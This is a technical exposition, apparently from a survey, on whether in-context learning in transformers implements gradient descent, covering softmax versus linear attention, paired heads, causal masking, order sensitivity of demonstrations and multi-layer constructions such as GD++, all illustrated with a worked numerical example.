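The second failure comes from the shared denominator. In linear attention, the query-side token adds 2 whether or not there are demonstrations, and the total is 2 + 11 = 13. In softmax attention its contribution falls from 1 to 0.24, because the demonstrations take most of the attention. If λ is the demonstrations' share of the sum of exponentials, then

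output = (1 − λ) · (attention to the query-side tokens alone) + λ · (attention to the demonstrations alone)

Here λ is 22.8/30.2, or about 0.76, and the output is 0.24·1 + 0.76·2.88 = 2.42. So the demonstrations both add ΔW to W_ZSL and shrink the zero-shot contribution that W_ZSL represented. The shrinking is like weight decay, except that its amount depends on the query. For the query (2, 4), λ is 0.88. Adding demonstrations also raises λ: if both are repeated five times, the query-side token contributes 0.06 for the original query.

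The exponential alone causes only the first failure, since without division the contributions still add up. Division causes both, even with raw scores.

### The rest of the layer

The scaling factor doesn't break the identity, because dividing every score by a fixed number only multiplies ΔW by a constant. In softmax attention, it even makes the linear approximation slightly better, because it shrinks the scores and the exponential is closer to a straight line near zero.

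Before attention, layer normalization subtracts the average of each token vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The trained multipliers that usually follow don't matter here. Attention then works on the normalized vectors, and the regrouping of v(k·q) still holds for them. But the output is no longer linear in the original query. For example, normalization turns the query token (1, 2, 0), which has a zero in place of the label, into (0, 1.22, −1.22), and it turns the doubled token (2, 4, 0) into the same vector.

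Normalization can also discard information about the rule that the demonstrations contain. The first demonstration, (1, 0) with label 2, becomes (0, −1.22, 1.22). So does the input (0, −1) with label 1, which contradicts the rule (2, 1), since that rule predicts −1. After normalization, no attention layer can distinguish the two. This loss is much less serious in language models, whose token vectors have thousands of entries, but it is noticeable in small regression models. When von Oswald and colleagues put layer normalization before a single layer of linear attention, the trained layer did worse than one gradient step and resembled it less closely, and extra heads hardly helped. On inputs much larger than those in training, however, the normalized layer did better than gradient descent, whose error grows steeply there.

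Rotary position encoding, which many current language models use, rotates each key and query by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at a given position, linear attention still equals a matrix times a vector, but the matrix is built from rotated keys and acts on a rotated query. Suppose that each position adds a quarter turn, which is unrealistically large, and that the demonstrations have keys (1, 0) and (1, 1), values 2 and 3, and positions 0 and 1. The second key rotates to (−1, 1), so ΔW is 2·(1, 0) + 3·(−1, 1) = (−1, 3). A query (1, 2) at position 2 rotates to (−1, −2) and gives the output −5. At position 4, the same query makes a full turn and gives 5. Without any rotation, it would give 11. If attention is read as a training step, what the inner model learned from a pair would depend on how far away the test input is.

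The identity still holds for attention when a feed-forward block follows, but it doesn't extend to the layer's output. The block applies a nonlinear function to the sum W_ZSL q + ΔW q, so the effects of the two terms no longer add up. Suppose a unit of the block subtracts 5 from its input and sets negative results to zero. With linear attention, the running example with the extra token gives this unit an input of 2 without demonstrations and 13 with them. The unit outputs 0 and 8, so an update of 11 changes the output by 8. Dherin and colleagues avoid both this problem and the one caused by softmax by moving the effect of the context into the block's weights, which is exact but works for only one query at a time.

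### A feature map for the exponential

The exponential can be made linear by changing what the matrix acts on. For vectors with two entries, we can write down features φ of the kind that Ren and Liu use, with exp(k·q) = φ(k)·φ(q). There is one for each pair of whole numbers a and b:

x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ / √(a! b!)

The dot product of the feature vectors of k and q is the power series of exp(k₁q₁) times that of exp(k₂q₂), which equals exp(k·q). For the first key, (1, 0), only the features with b = 0 are nonzero, and the sum is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + …, or about 2.72, which matches exp(k·q).

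Exponential attention without division is again a matrix times a vector, Σᵢ vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ times φ(q), and the matrix is the same for every query. One drawback is that the matrix is infinitely large, because φ has infinitely many features. Cutting the series off after the eighth power reproduces the exponential of a score of 3 to within half a percent, but this takes 45 features for vectors with two entries and about 12 billion for vectors with 64. Random features require much less computation. Ren and Liu mention one such feature, exp(w·x − |x|²/2), where w is a random Gaussian vector. The product of this feature for k and for q, averaged over many draws of w, approaches exp(k·q).

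The more serious problem is that the update no longer applies to the kind of weights Dai and colleagues had in mind. It acts on features of the query, so the inner model is a nonlinear function of q, and no matrix in the transformer has the right shape to receive the update. Even with the feature map, the denominator still depends on the query.

### Gradient descent on functions

Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, avoid the infinite matrix by letting the inner model be a function f, with no weights at all. The loss is the squared error of f on the demonstrations. A kernel K fixes which functions count as close to each other, and with that notion of distance, a gradient step is

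f(x) ← f(x) + r Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) K(xᵢ, x)

Each demonstration adds to f a copy of the kernel centered on its input, multiplied by the remaining error and the step size r. If f starts at zero, the errors are the labels, and the first step is attention with K in place of the dot product. When K is the dot product, this is ordinary gradient descent on a linear rule, so the construction of von Oswald and colleagues is a special case. The match between attention and gradient descent is exact for any kernel, and further layers can implement further steps.

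With K(x, x′) = exp(x·x′) and r = 0.1, the first step in the running example gives 1.36 and 2.76 on the demonstrations, whose labels are 2 and 3, and 6.57 on the query. With more steps, the demonstration outputs converge to their labels and the query output converges to 5.72. This is gradient descent on a squared error fixed in advance, but the result differs from the linear rule's answer of 4 because the exponential kernel favors curved functions, which may or may not be a fault depending on the task.

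The result does not quite cover softmax attention, because a kernel has to be symmetric and softmax weights are not. For example, k₂ gets a weight of 0.50 when k₁ is the query, but k₁ gets 0.27 when k₂ is the query. Cheng and colleagues, who call the two algorithms very similar, show that the softmax version of the step differs from the exponential one only by the factor 1/Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x). But the difference is not small, because the factor sets a separate step size for every point at which we evaluate f. In the running example, this step size is about four times as large at k₁ as at the query.

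Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference matters in practice. They drew random functions from Gaussian processes, in which a kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated, and trained small transformers to predict the functions from a few examples. Among the types of attention other than softmax, the one whose activation matched the data's kernel was usually the most accurate, as their theory predicts for deep models. On data from the exponential kernel, though, three layers of softmax attention were more accurate than three layers of the matching exponential attention once the prompt had at least six demonstrations. With six demonstrations and five or more layers, exponential attention was more accurate. They conjecture that softmax attention implements a different algorithm that needs fewer steps but more data. If so, a softmax transformer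 may only approximate functional gradient descent.

A single softmax head can also be described as kernel smoothing, an older method that involves no loss or gradient steps. Kernel smoothing, which Nadaraya and Watson introduced in 1964, averages labels with weights that grow with the similarity of the inputs. For one layer, the two descriptions give the same formula, so the output can't be used to choose between them. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the smoothing view is too narrow for deeper models, where later layers can work on the errors that earlier ones left.

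### Small scores and paired heads

When all scores are close to zero, exp(s) is approximately 1 + s, and softmax attention over n tokens becomes

output ≈ v̄ + (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ ((kᵢ − k̄)·q)

where v̄ and k̄ are the average value and the average key. For the query (0.1, 0.2), the scores in the running example are 0.1 and 0.3. The formula gives 2.55 and softmax gives 2.5498, so the approximation is excellent. But linear attention gives 1.1, or 0.55 after dividing by n. Small scores make softmax attention linear up to a constant, without making it equal to linear attention.

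This differs from linear attention in two ways. It includes a constant prediction, v̄, that doesn't depend on the query, and it centers the keys. Centering changes the update to (0, 0.25), whereas linear attention divided by 2 would give (2.5, 1.5). Both keys have a 1 in their first entry, so subtracting the average key removes all the information the demonstrations provide about the first coefficient.

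A second head can cancel the constant, as Von Oswald and colleagues discovered by chance when training models. A single softmax head could not match the loss of one gradient step with any learning rate or initial weights they tried. Two heads came much closer but still fell short. In each head, the product of the key and query matrices had large off-diagonal entries, which mix different entries of the inputs. These had nearly opposite values in the two heads, so they canceled in the sum and left the diagonal matrix that a gradient step requires.

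Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024) point out in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression* that softmax weights are always positive, while a linear rule often needs to subtract a label. Subtracting one head's output from another's makes negative weights possible. They also derived the error of a single head for long, noise-free prompts. For inputs with five entries and n demonstrations, their formula gives a minimum error of about 19/n times the error from always guessing zero. The best gradient step reduces this to about 6/n, so using only one softmax head roughly triples the error.

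He, Pan and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*. They trained single softmax layers with different numbers of heads on prompts of 40 noisy demonstrations with five-dimensional inputs. Starting from random weights, every head ended up with a simple form that has two parameters: ω, which multiplies the scores, and μ, which multiplies the head's output.

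| Layer | ω | μ |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.52 | 1.42 |
| Two heads, first | 0.13 | 3.50 |
| Two heads, second | −0.13 | −3.50 |

The paired heads keep the scores small, where the exponential is nearly linear, and compensate with a large output multiplier. The constants cancel because the two values of μ add to zero. In the running example, the heads' label averages are 2.563 and 2.437, a difference of 0.126. Multiplying that by 3.50 gives 0.44. Doubling the query gives 0.87, almost twice as much, so the pair nearly fixes the first failure.

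The pair computes one gradient step with centered inputs. Its learning rate is 2ωμ, which is about 0.89 in the trained model, close to the best value of 0.88 that He and colleagues predict in theory. Centering makes little difference in their experiments because the average of 40 inputs drawn around zero is close to zero. In the running example, however, a step with the same learning rate but no centering would give 4.88 on the query instead of 0.44.

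Models with more heads learned the same function. With four heads, one was positive, two jointly acted as the negative head, and the fourth shrank to nearly nothing. When He and colleagues replaced the exponential with other functions that are approximately linear near zero, such as 1 + tanh(x), and kept the division, the learning rate stayed between 0.88 and 1.01. This is good evidence that these layers use the exponential only for its slope at zero.

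They prove that a pair can come as close as we like to the centered step if ω shrinks while ωμ stays fixed. Their proof that this is also the best solution is weaker because it uses an approximate loss and considers only weights that already have the paired form.

Softmax's division helps when the prompt length changes. Linear attention only sums its terms, so its weights must include a factor of 1/n, where n is the prompt length used in training. When He and colleagues trained models on 40 demonstrations and tested them on 10 to 100, linear attention's error began to rise beyond 40, while the softmax models' error kept falling. The running example shows why. Repeating both demonstrations in the prompt doubles linear attention's output from 11 to 22 but leaves softmax attention's output at 2.88.

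Multiple heads do not always form pairs, however. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts whose labels have several parts, each following its own linear rule. They proved that, from suitable starting weights, each head comes to handle one of these tasks. The loss falls slowly at first, then drops suddenly as the heads specialize. A layer with as many heads as tasks outperforms the best single head by a factor equal to the number of heads. But a head that handles a task alone has no second head to cancel its constant and its curvature. It behaves like the lone head in the table, which He and colleagues describe as a kernel smoother. This gain comes from dividing the tasks among heads, so better performance with more heads is not by itself a sign of gradient descent.

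### Very long prompts

Softmax attention can also become linear when the scores are large, if there are enough tokens. The simplest case has single-number keys from a standard Gaussian distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−k²/2). In an infinitely long prompt, attention multiplies this density by exp(kq), and

exp(kq) · exp(−k²/2) = exp(q²/2) · exp(−(k − q)²/2)

The factor exp(q²/2) is the same for every key, so normalization cancels it. This leaves a Gaussian of the same width, centered on q instead of 0, so the weighted average of the keys is q. If the values follow a linear rule, v = wk, their average is wq, which is linear in the query even though each weight is exponential.

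The same steps work for vectors. If the keys come from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the average key is Σq, and the output is the linear attention output divided by the number of tokens. Suppose the running example had infinitely many demonstrations of the rule (2, 1), with standard Gaussian inputs. The average key for the query (1, 2) would be (1, 2), and softmax attention would output 2·1 + 1·2 = 4, the correct answer. For (2, 4) it would output 8.

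Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, study how quickly finite prompts approach this limit, which they take from Castin and colleagues (2025). Their bound on the average squared difference falls as the prompt grows, but it falls more slowly when the tokens are more spread out. They also show that training stays close to its infinite-prompt version, so a softmax layer trained on long enough regression prompts gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error, though they don't say how long the prompts must be.

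Long prompts can substitute for small scores only up to a point, because when attention weights are uneven, a few tokens dominate the average. The effective number of tokens is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For n tokens whose scores are Gaussian with variance s², this is roughly n/exp(s²). At a variance of 1, the divisor is only 2.7. With standard Gaussian keys, the query (1, 2) gives a variance of 5 and a divisor of 148, so a thousand demonstrations have an effective number of about seven. The query (2, 4) gives a variance of 20 and a divisor of nearly 500 million.

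Boursier and Boyer compared softmax with linear attention that divides by the actual prompt length, using five-entry inputs with noisy labels. The outputs, the gradients and the course of training all became more alike as prompts grew. Linear attention had the lower error at every length, by a shrinking margin. He and colleagues report an advantage for softmax, but from a different comparison. They held the factor 1/n fixed and changed the prompt length after training, whereas Boursier and Boyer trained and tested at the same length.

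### Do language models meet these conditions?

The linear approximation is good when scores are small, or when their variance is moderate and the prompt contains many independent, roughly Gaussian tokens. Even then, the keys must average about zero, or the update will use the keys minus their mean instead of the keys themselves. Something must also cancel the constant term.

Language models cannot have small scores everywhere, because some of their heads copy information from one particular token. To put 99% of its attention on one token out of 1,000, a head must give that token a score about 11.5 higher than each of the others. The exponential of 11.5 is about 99,000, but its linear approximation is 12.5. In the gradient-descent account, such heads are needed to combine inputs with their labels, and von Oswald and colleagues could train this step only with softmax. The approximation could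 therefore hold at most for the later heads that carry information from the demonstrations to the query. If those heads look up the label of the most similar demonstration, as Gao and Gao's circuits suggest, selective attention would help them too.

A long prompt doesn't clearly make the approximation accurate. It may contain thousands of tokens, but neighboring words depend on each other, and a few-shot prompt often has fewer than ten demonstrations. The keys also need not average to zero.

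Language models could still contain paired heads, since every layer has many heads. But the pairs in these experiments come from training on linear regression, where canceling the constant directly lowers the loss. It is less clear that forming such pairs would lower the loss on ordinary text. One could test this directly by recording the scores and outputs of the heads that attend to the demonstrations in a pretrained model, and checking how much of each output the first-order formula explains.

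## Causal masking, online updates and the order of examples

A gradient step on a whole batch of examples does not depend on their order. But a language model processes its demonstrations from left to right, and rearranging them can change its answer. Some researchers treat this as evidence against the gradient-descent account of in-context learning. Others reply that gradient descent on one example at a time also depends on order.

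### Linear attention as a running sum

Under a causal mask, linear attention can keep a running total S and add one outer product for each new token:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The output for a query at position t is Sₜq. This looks like online learning, in which a program updates its weights after each example and never revisits earlier examples. In the running example, S starts at (0, 0) and becomes (2, 0) after the first demonstration and (5, 3) after the second. Swapping the demonstrations changes the intermediate total to (3, 3) but leaves the final total at (5, 3).

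The order of the examples does not affect the sum of the updates, because each update is a gradient step on the inner-product loss, whose gradient does not depend on the current weights. With fixed keys and values, online and batch learning on this loss therefore give the same final weights.

### The delta rule

Squared error behaves differently. For a single example the loss is ½|v − Wk|² and its gradient is −(v − Wk)kᵀ, so one step with learning rate η gives

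W ← W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ

This is the delta rule. It adds only the part of the target that the weights do not yet predict, and that part depends on which examples came earlier. With η = 0.25 and weights that start at zero, the running example gives:

| Order | Weights after one example | Error on the next example | Final weights | Query output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), then (1, 1) | (0.5, 0) | 2.5 | (1.125, 0.625) | 2.375 |
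| (1, 1), then (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.25 | (1.0625, 0.75) | 2.5625 |

A batch step at the same rate gives 2.75. For two examples, the online result equals the batch result minus a correction:

η² · (earlier target) · (k₁·k₂) · (later key)

If the keys are orthogonal, the correction is zero and the order doesn't matter. The correction also shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so a rate ten times smaller makes the gap between the two orders a hundred times smaller.

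A linear attention layer cannot apply the delta rule to raw labels. To get 2.375, the value for (1, 1) would have to be based on the error 2.5 instead of the label 3, which requires first computing the 0.5 that the first demonstration predicts for (1, 1). In a standard transformer, only earlier layers could supply such errors. Some other architectures, such as DeltaNet, build the delta rule into the layer itself.

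### How order enters a transformer

In a real model, the keys and values depend on the order of the demonstrations. By the second layer, each demonstration's vector includes information from the demonstrations before it but not those after it, so moving a demonstration changes its own key and value as well as those of others. Position encoding can also make order matter. Rotary encoding, for example, makes an attention score depend on the distance between the key and the query.

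Causal masking can have a large effect on accuracy. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions about a passage. When the answer options come before the passage, the mask prevents them from attending to it. To isolate this effect, one experiment kept the passage first but blocked the options' attention to it. Average accuracy across 21 language models and four datasets fell by 26.8 points to 42.5%. The paper studies the order of parts within a single question, not the order of demonstrations, but the mask works the same way in both cases.

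### What a stack of causal layers computes

*CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023) compares the gradient-descent construction under a causal mask and under a prefix mask, which lets all demonstrations attend to one another. Every layer uses the matrices that perform a gradient step on the squared error from zero, so each demonstration token stores its remaining error after every layer.

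With a prefix mask, each layer subtracts the same inner model's prediction from every token, so the stack performs ordinary gradient descent and converges to the least-squares solution. With a causal mask, the prediction subtracted at position j depends only on demonstrations 1 to j, so every position has its own inner model. The errors at early positions are biased because those models use few examples, and later positions use those errors in their own updates.

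The running example, with the factor η/N = 0.25, shows the effect on the query output:

| Layers | Prefix mask | Causal mask, (1, 0) first | Causal mask, (1, 1) first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 3.6875 | 3.875 | 4.0625 |
| Infinitely many | 4 | 3.5 | 5 |

The mask makes no difference after one layer, because the query attends to both demonstrations and their labels have not yet changed. From the second layer on, the order of the demonstrations matters. In the first order, (1, 0) has a remaining error of 1.5 after one layer, but with a prefix mask it would be 0.75.

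Ding and colleagues prove that the weights in the last row come from a single pass of the delta rule, with the learning rate for each example equal to 1/|k|². At this rate, each step fits the newest example exactly, even if it makes the fit to the others worse. In the first order, the step on (1, 1) changes the weights from (2, 0) to (2.5, 0.5). The new weights correctly predict 3 for (1, 1), but they predict 2.5 for (1, 0), whose label is 2.

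Online gradient descent generally needs a shrinking learning rate to converge to the best solution. The learning rate here does not shrink, so Ding and colleagues conclude that a causal stack may not reach the least-squares solution even with unlimited layers and demonstrations. This is right for noisy labels, because the weights always fit the noise in the latest label, but too pessimistic for noise-free ones. Fitting one equation at a time is the Kaczmarz algorithm, a 1937 method for solving linear systems, which converges if the equations are consistent and the inputs keep covering all directions.

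The simulations by Ding and colleagues, which have no label noise, are consistent with this account. They used the constructed matrices and inputs with 16 entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With 40 demonstrations, the causal stack's squared error on the queries stayed above 0.1 however many layers they added, while the prefix stack's error kept falling. With infinitely many layers, the causal error fell below 0.01 only after more than 100 demonstrations. This is about what one would expect from the Kaczmarz algorithm. Each demonstration removes on average 1/16 of the remaining squared error in the weights, so the expected query error falls from 5.3 initially to 0.4 after 40 demonstrations and 0.01 after about 100. Convergence was even slower when the researchers shifted the inputs away from zero, so that they pointed in more similar directions.

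*Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (Sander and Peyré, 2024) proves convergence for a different kind of data, sequences in which each vector is a fixed function of the previous one. If the function is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), a causal stack with linear attention predicts the next vector with an error that almost always falls exponentially as the sequence grows. The paper also covers periodic sequences, for exponential and softmax attention. Again, the data contain no noise. The causal mask therefore mainly hurts predictions from short or noisy prompts, and few-shot prompts are often both short and noisy.

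### Experiments with the two masks

Trained models might not use the construction, so Ding and colleagues also trained 24-layer softmax transformers on prompts of 40 demonstrations. On linear regression, the squared error was 0.0025 with the prefix mask and 0.016 with the causal mask. On a three-class task, the error rates were 27.6% with the prefix mask and 32.1% with the causal mask. Shuffling the demonstrations during training helped the causal models. It almost closed the gap in classification, where the error rates were 26.1% with the prefix mask and 26.2% with the causal mask, but in regression the causal error was still about four times as high.

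For language models, they pretrained T5 models of three sizes from scratch with each mask and then fine-tuned them on instructions. They also fine-tuned three PaLM 2 models, which had been through a mixture of pretraining objectives, with each mask. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, with five demonstrations:

| Model | Prefix mask | Causal mask |
|---|---|---|
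| T5 Base | 28.8% | 28.0% |
| T5 Large | 32.0% | 26.9% |
| T5 XL | 39.5% | 30.5% |
| PaLM 2 Gecko | 46.6% | 43.3% |
| PaLM 2 Otter | 64.8% | 61.0% |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.4% | 78.0% |

The prefix mask does better in every comparison, but this is weak evidence for the theory because the mask also lets the words within a question attend to later words in the same question. That could improve the model's reading of the question whether or not it performs gradient descent. One experiment by Ding and colleagues helps separate the two benefits. They fine-tuned PaLI-X, a model with 55 billion weights that handles images and text, to write image captions after four demonstrations. The prefix mask scored 106.7 on a standard caption metric and the causal mask 102.3. An intermediate mask, which exposes the model to one complete example at a time, scored 104.8. So less than half of the gap came from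 the benefit that the theory concerns, letting demonstrations attend to later demonstrations.

In a footnote, they add that they do not claim a prefix mask would necessarily do better in models pretrained with only a causal mask, such as the GPT family.

### Models trained to predict sequences

The theorem by Ding and colleagues concerns one construction, although their paper's title suggests a limit on causal models in general. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) agree that stacking causal gradient steps gives a biased algorithm. They propose another construction that avoids the problem, in which most layers transform the query instead of correcting the labels.

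In the running example, adding up kᵢkᵢᵀ over the demonstrations gives a matrix whose inverse turns the query (1, 2) into (−1, 3):

```
  2   1                         1   −1       1        −1
          has the inverse                ×       =
  1   1                        −1    2       2         3
```

The dot products of the keys with the new query are −1 and 2, so linear attention gives 2·(−1) + 3·2 = 4, the correct answer. A single layer cannot invert a matrix, but a stack of layers can approximate the result of the inversion, with each layer adding a further correction to the query. The causal mask does not interfere with this, because the corrections use only the original inputs, which stay the same from layer to layer, and the query can attend to all of them. The order of the demonstrations therefore has no effect on the answer.

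To find out what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues trained models to predict the next vector at every position in generated sequences. Each vector is the previous one multiplied by a random orthogonal matrix, plus noise, and each sequence has its own matrix. This task is closer to language modeling than the regression prompts in the group's earlier paper, because nothing marks which vectors are inputs and which are labels.

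When each token already combined a vector with the one before it, a single causal layer of linear attention learned to take almost exactly one gradient step at each position, on the squared error over everything up to that position. The mask therefore gives a full-batch step on a growing batch, not a series of online steps. Six-layer linear models matched the error of six steps of the query-transforming algorithm, even though the researchers had tuned that algorithm for low error, not for similarity to the models. They could also describe the trained weights of such a model with 16 numbers per head instead of 3,200.

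Standard softmax transformers had to learn to combine neighboring vectors themselves, and did so in the first layer. A linear readout recovered both the next vector and the transformed query more accurately from deeper layers, as the theory predicts. A successful readout shows that the information is present, but does not show that the model uses it. The researchers also replaced individual softmax layers with linear ones trained to imitate them. This barely changed the error when the vectors had enough entries, except in the first layer, where copying requires sharp attention.

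These results support the gradient-descent account, but they come from tasks for which least squares is close to the ideal method. Text is very different from a noisy linear system, and von Oswald and colleagues say that more work is needed outside this controlled setting.

They then gave the trained models ordinary few-shot regression prompts, with alternating inputs and labels. The error fell as the number of examples grew, although the models had never trained on such prompts. But the first layer still paired every token with the next one. In the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, this creates the correct pairs x₁→y₁ and x₂→y₂ and the meaningless pair y₁→x₂. A prompt with n examples has n − 1 of these false pairs, and they made the error rise briefly before it fell. Training a single separator token to insert between examples reduced the problem. The false pairs are another reason order matters,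 since rearranging the examples changes which label comes before which input.

### Does order sensitivity rule out gradient descent?

Shen and colleagues argue directly for language models that in-context learning is not equivalent to full-batch gradient descent, because only in-context learning is sensitive to the order of the demonstrations. If in-context learning were equivalent to a training algorithm, reordering the demonstrations would change the outputs of both in exactly the same way. They apply the argument both to training the whole language model and to training an inner model.

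Any consistent effect of order is enough for this argument, but the size of the effect varies a lot. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models on ten sets of demonstrations, each in ten orders. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.0 percentage points across orders and 2.3 across sets, so order mattered almost as much as the choice of examples. They cite earlier work in which reordering changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of points. By contrast, *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports a standard deviation across orders of only 11% of the mean loss and treats the effect as minor.

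Shen and colleagues also compared how the order of examples affects prompting and training. They gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations from AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic, in ten different orders. They measured how much each vocabulary token's probability varied across the orders, then combined the results. They did the same after fine-tuning the model on the eight examples with gradient descent, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch, and with Adam. Prompting was much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning with any of the three methods. Changing the batch size, including to a single example, did not alter this, and Qwen-7B and GPT-J showed the same pattern.

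Deutch and colleagues reply that the objection applies only to full-batch training, not to gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time. Dai and colleagues had already trained this way in their comparison, taking one step per demonstration in prompt order.

The reply is correct within its scope. The SGD results do not refute it, because Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the examples and measured every 20 passes. Repetition tends to erase the effect of order, and they observed sensitivity falling during training. In the running example, the delta rule gives 2.375 and 2.5625 for the two orders after one pass, 4.01 and 4.05 after 20, and practically 4 for both after 200. A prompt presents each demonstration once, so the fair comparison is with a single pass.

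The argument against an inner model has another gap, because it assumes that the inner training receives the same examples whatever order the tokens come in. In the two-layer causal stack above, each layer takes a squared-error step on the tokens it receives, yet the output is 3.875 in one order and 4.0625 in the other. We should expect gradient steps under a causal mask to be sensitive to order, as long as they work by correcting labels.

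The case against an exact match with full-batch training of the language model itself still stands, but Dai and colleagues never tested for that match. Deutch and colleagues only remove a contradiction. The theorem requires the two procedures to depend on order in the same way, and both could depend on it differently. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would fine-tune for one pass in each of the ten orders and check whether the orders that favor a particular label in training also favor it in prompting.

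The closest evidence on the mechanism comes from Gao and Gao, who studied sentence classification with arbitrary labels in Qwen3-4B. Reordering twelve demonstrations left the model's average preference for the correct label unchanged, but on half of the individual prompts it changed the odds by a factor of more than 2.7. The heads that retrieve labels give more weight to later positions, so the last demonstration gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first, other things being equal. Another 24 heads make the most recent label less likely, which cancels this bias on average. When Gao and Gao disabled these 24 heads, the model assigned a higher probability to whichever label came last.

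The delta rule also favors recent examples, but for a different reason. A demonstration has less influence when earlier ones already predict its label, and order has no effect if the keys are orthogonal. A preference for late positions requires no error signal and affects every demonstration, however predictable its label. On this task, at least, much of the sensitivity to order seems to come from the demonstrations' positions rather than from online gradient descent.

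## Whether stacked layers perform several steps

One gradient step from zero removes only part of the error. With ten demonstrations and ten-dimensional inputs, the best single layer of linear attention still has about half the error of always guessing zero. But GPT-3 has 96 layers, and if each took another step on the same problem, the model could fit its demonstrations closely. Whether stacked layers do this depends on what each layer passes to the next.

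### Passing on the errors

In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each demonstration token stores an input xⱼ and a label entry rⱼ. If the inner model starts at zero, one layer changes every label entry as follows:

rⱼ ← rⱼ − a Σᵢ rᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ)

Here a is the learning rate divided by the number of demonstrations. The values in the sum are the current label entries, so a second layer with the same matrices works on the errors left by the first. In the running example with a = 0.25, the first layer leaves errors of 0.75 and 1, as before, and the second leaves 0.3125 on both demonstrations. The query token accumulates the corrections from all layers, so the predictions after one, two and three layers are again 2.75, 3.69 and 4.00.

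Ding and colleagues found the original paper's extension to several layers unclear, but Gatmiry and colleagues have since written out the recursion. Let w* be the true rule and C = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ. With the same matrices in every layer, the label entry of demonstration j after K layers is

w*ᵀ(I − aC)ᴷxⱼ

This is exactly the error that K steps of gradient descent from zero would leave.

For stacked layers to perform several steps, attention has to update the demonstration tokens as well as the query and write the errors where the next layer reads its values. If attention changed only the query token, the demonstrations would keep their original labels, and every layer would add the same correction, as repeated steps on the inner-product loss do. Dai and colleagues' derivation gives every layer an implicit update but imposes neither condition, so stacking these updates does not by itself produce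 a multi-step algorithm.

A stack could also pass the inner model's weights from block to block. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) points out that each block then typically needs both the original inputs and the previous block's updated weights. Correcting the labels instead needs less extra space, because the tokens already have room for them.

### GD++ and badly conditioned inputs

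Von Oswald and colleagues trained two deeper linear attention models, one that applied a single layer twice with the same weights and one that stacked five layers with separate weights. Both had a lower loss than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. Early in training the models resembled plain gradient descent, but by the end they matched a variant that the researchers call GD++.

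In GD++, each layer corrects the labels as before and also changes every input, including the query's:

x ← (I − γC)x

A single head can do both if the value includes the demonstration's input as well as its error, and the projection matrix multiplies the input part by −γ. The query changes in the same way as the demonstrations, so the remaining errors are still a linear function of the inputs.

This helps because a plain gradient step reduces the error faster in some directions than in others. In certain directions, multiplying by C only stretches a vector, and the stretching factors are the eigenvalues of C. In the running example they are 2.62 and 0.38. A plain step with a = 0.25 leaves 35% of the error in the first direction but 90% in the second. A longer step would reduce the error in the second direction faster, but above a = 0.76 the error in the first would grow. The ratio of the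 largest to the smallest eigenvalue, here 6.9, is the condition number. When it is high, the data are badly conditioned and gradient descent is slow.

GD++ turns an eigenvalue λ into λ(1 − γλ)², which shrinks large eigenvalues more than small ones as long as γλ stays below 1. With γ = 0.2, the eigenvalues in the running example become 0.59 and 0.33, and the condition number falls to 1.8. A plain step at the best fixed learning rate then leaves at most 29% of the error, compared with up to 75% before the change.

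Von Oswald and colleagues compared this explanation with their trained models. Across 10,000 tasks with 25 demonstrations each, the eigenvalues ranged from 0.097 to 7.7, a ratio of about 80. The trained looped model had a γ of 0.099, which reduces the ratio to about 16 according to the formula. They call the argument heuristic, and the trained values of γ differed slightly from its predictions.

The evidence is strongest for the looped model. Averaging its weights with those of the GD++ construction did not raise the loss, and the two models behaved alike on inputs outside the training range. For the five-layer model, the researchers tuned ten numbers, a learning rate and a γ for each layer. Its predictions agreed almost perfectly with those of the construction, but averaging the weights raised the loss. The researchers suspect that their correction for scale was too simple, but the five-layer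 model might also reach the same predictions in a somewhat different way.

### What training finds in deeper models

Ahn and colleagues analyzed the training loss of such stacks. If attention may change only the label entries, L layers perform L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, and each layer can have its own preconditioner. For two layers and isotropic inputs, they prove that diagonal preconditioners, which give each entry of the input its own step size, can achieve the lowest loss of any symmetric ones. For more layers, they prove the weaker result that setting every layer's preconditioner to the inverse of the input covariance, scaled by a step size, gives a stationary point or at least comes arbitrarily close to one. They also prove that the loss can have several stationary points, so training could end at a different one.

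Their experiments suggest that training finds the predicted solution. The loss of three layers trained on prompts with 20 demonstrations of five-entry inputs fell almost to zero. After correction for the covariance, all three preconditioners were close to multiples of the identity matrix, with step sizes of about 0.69, 0.43 and 1.72.

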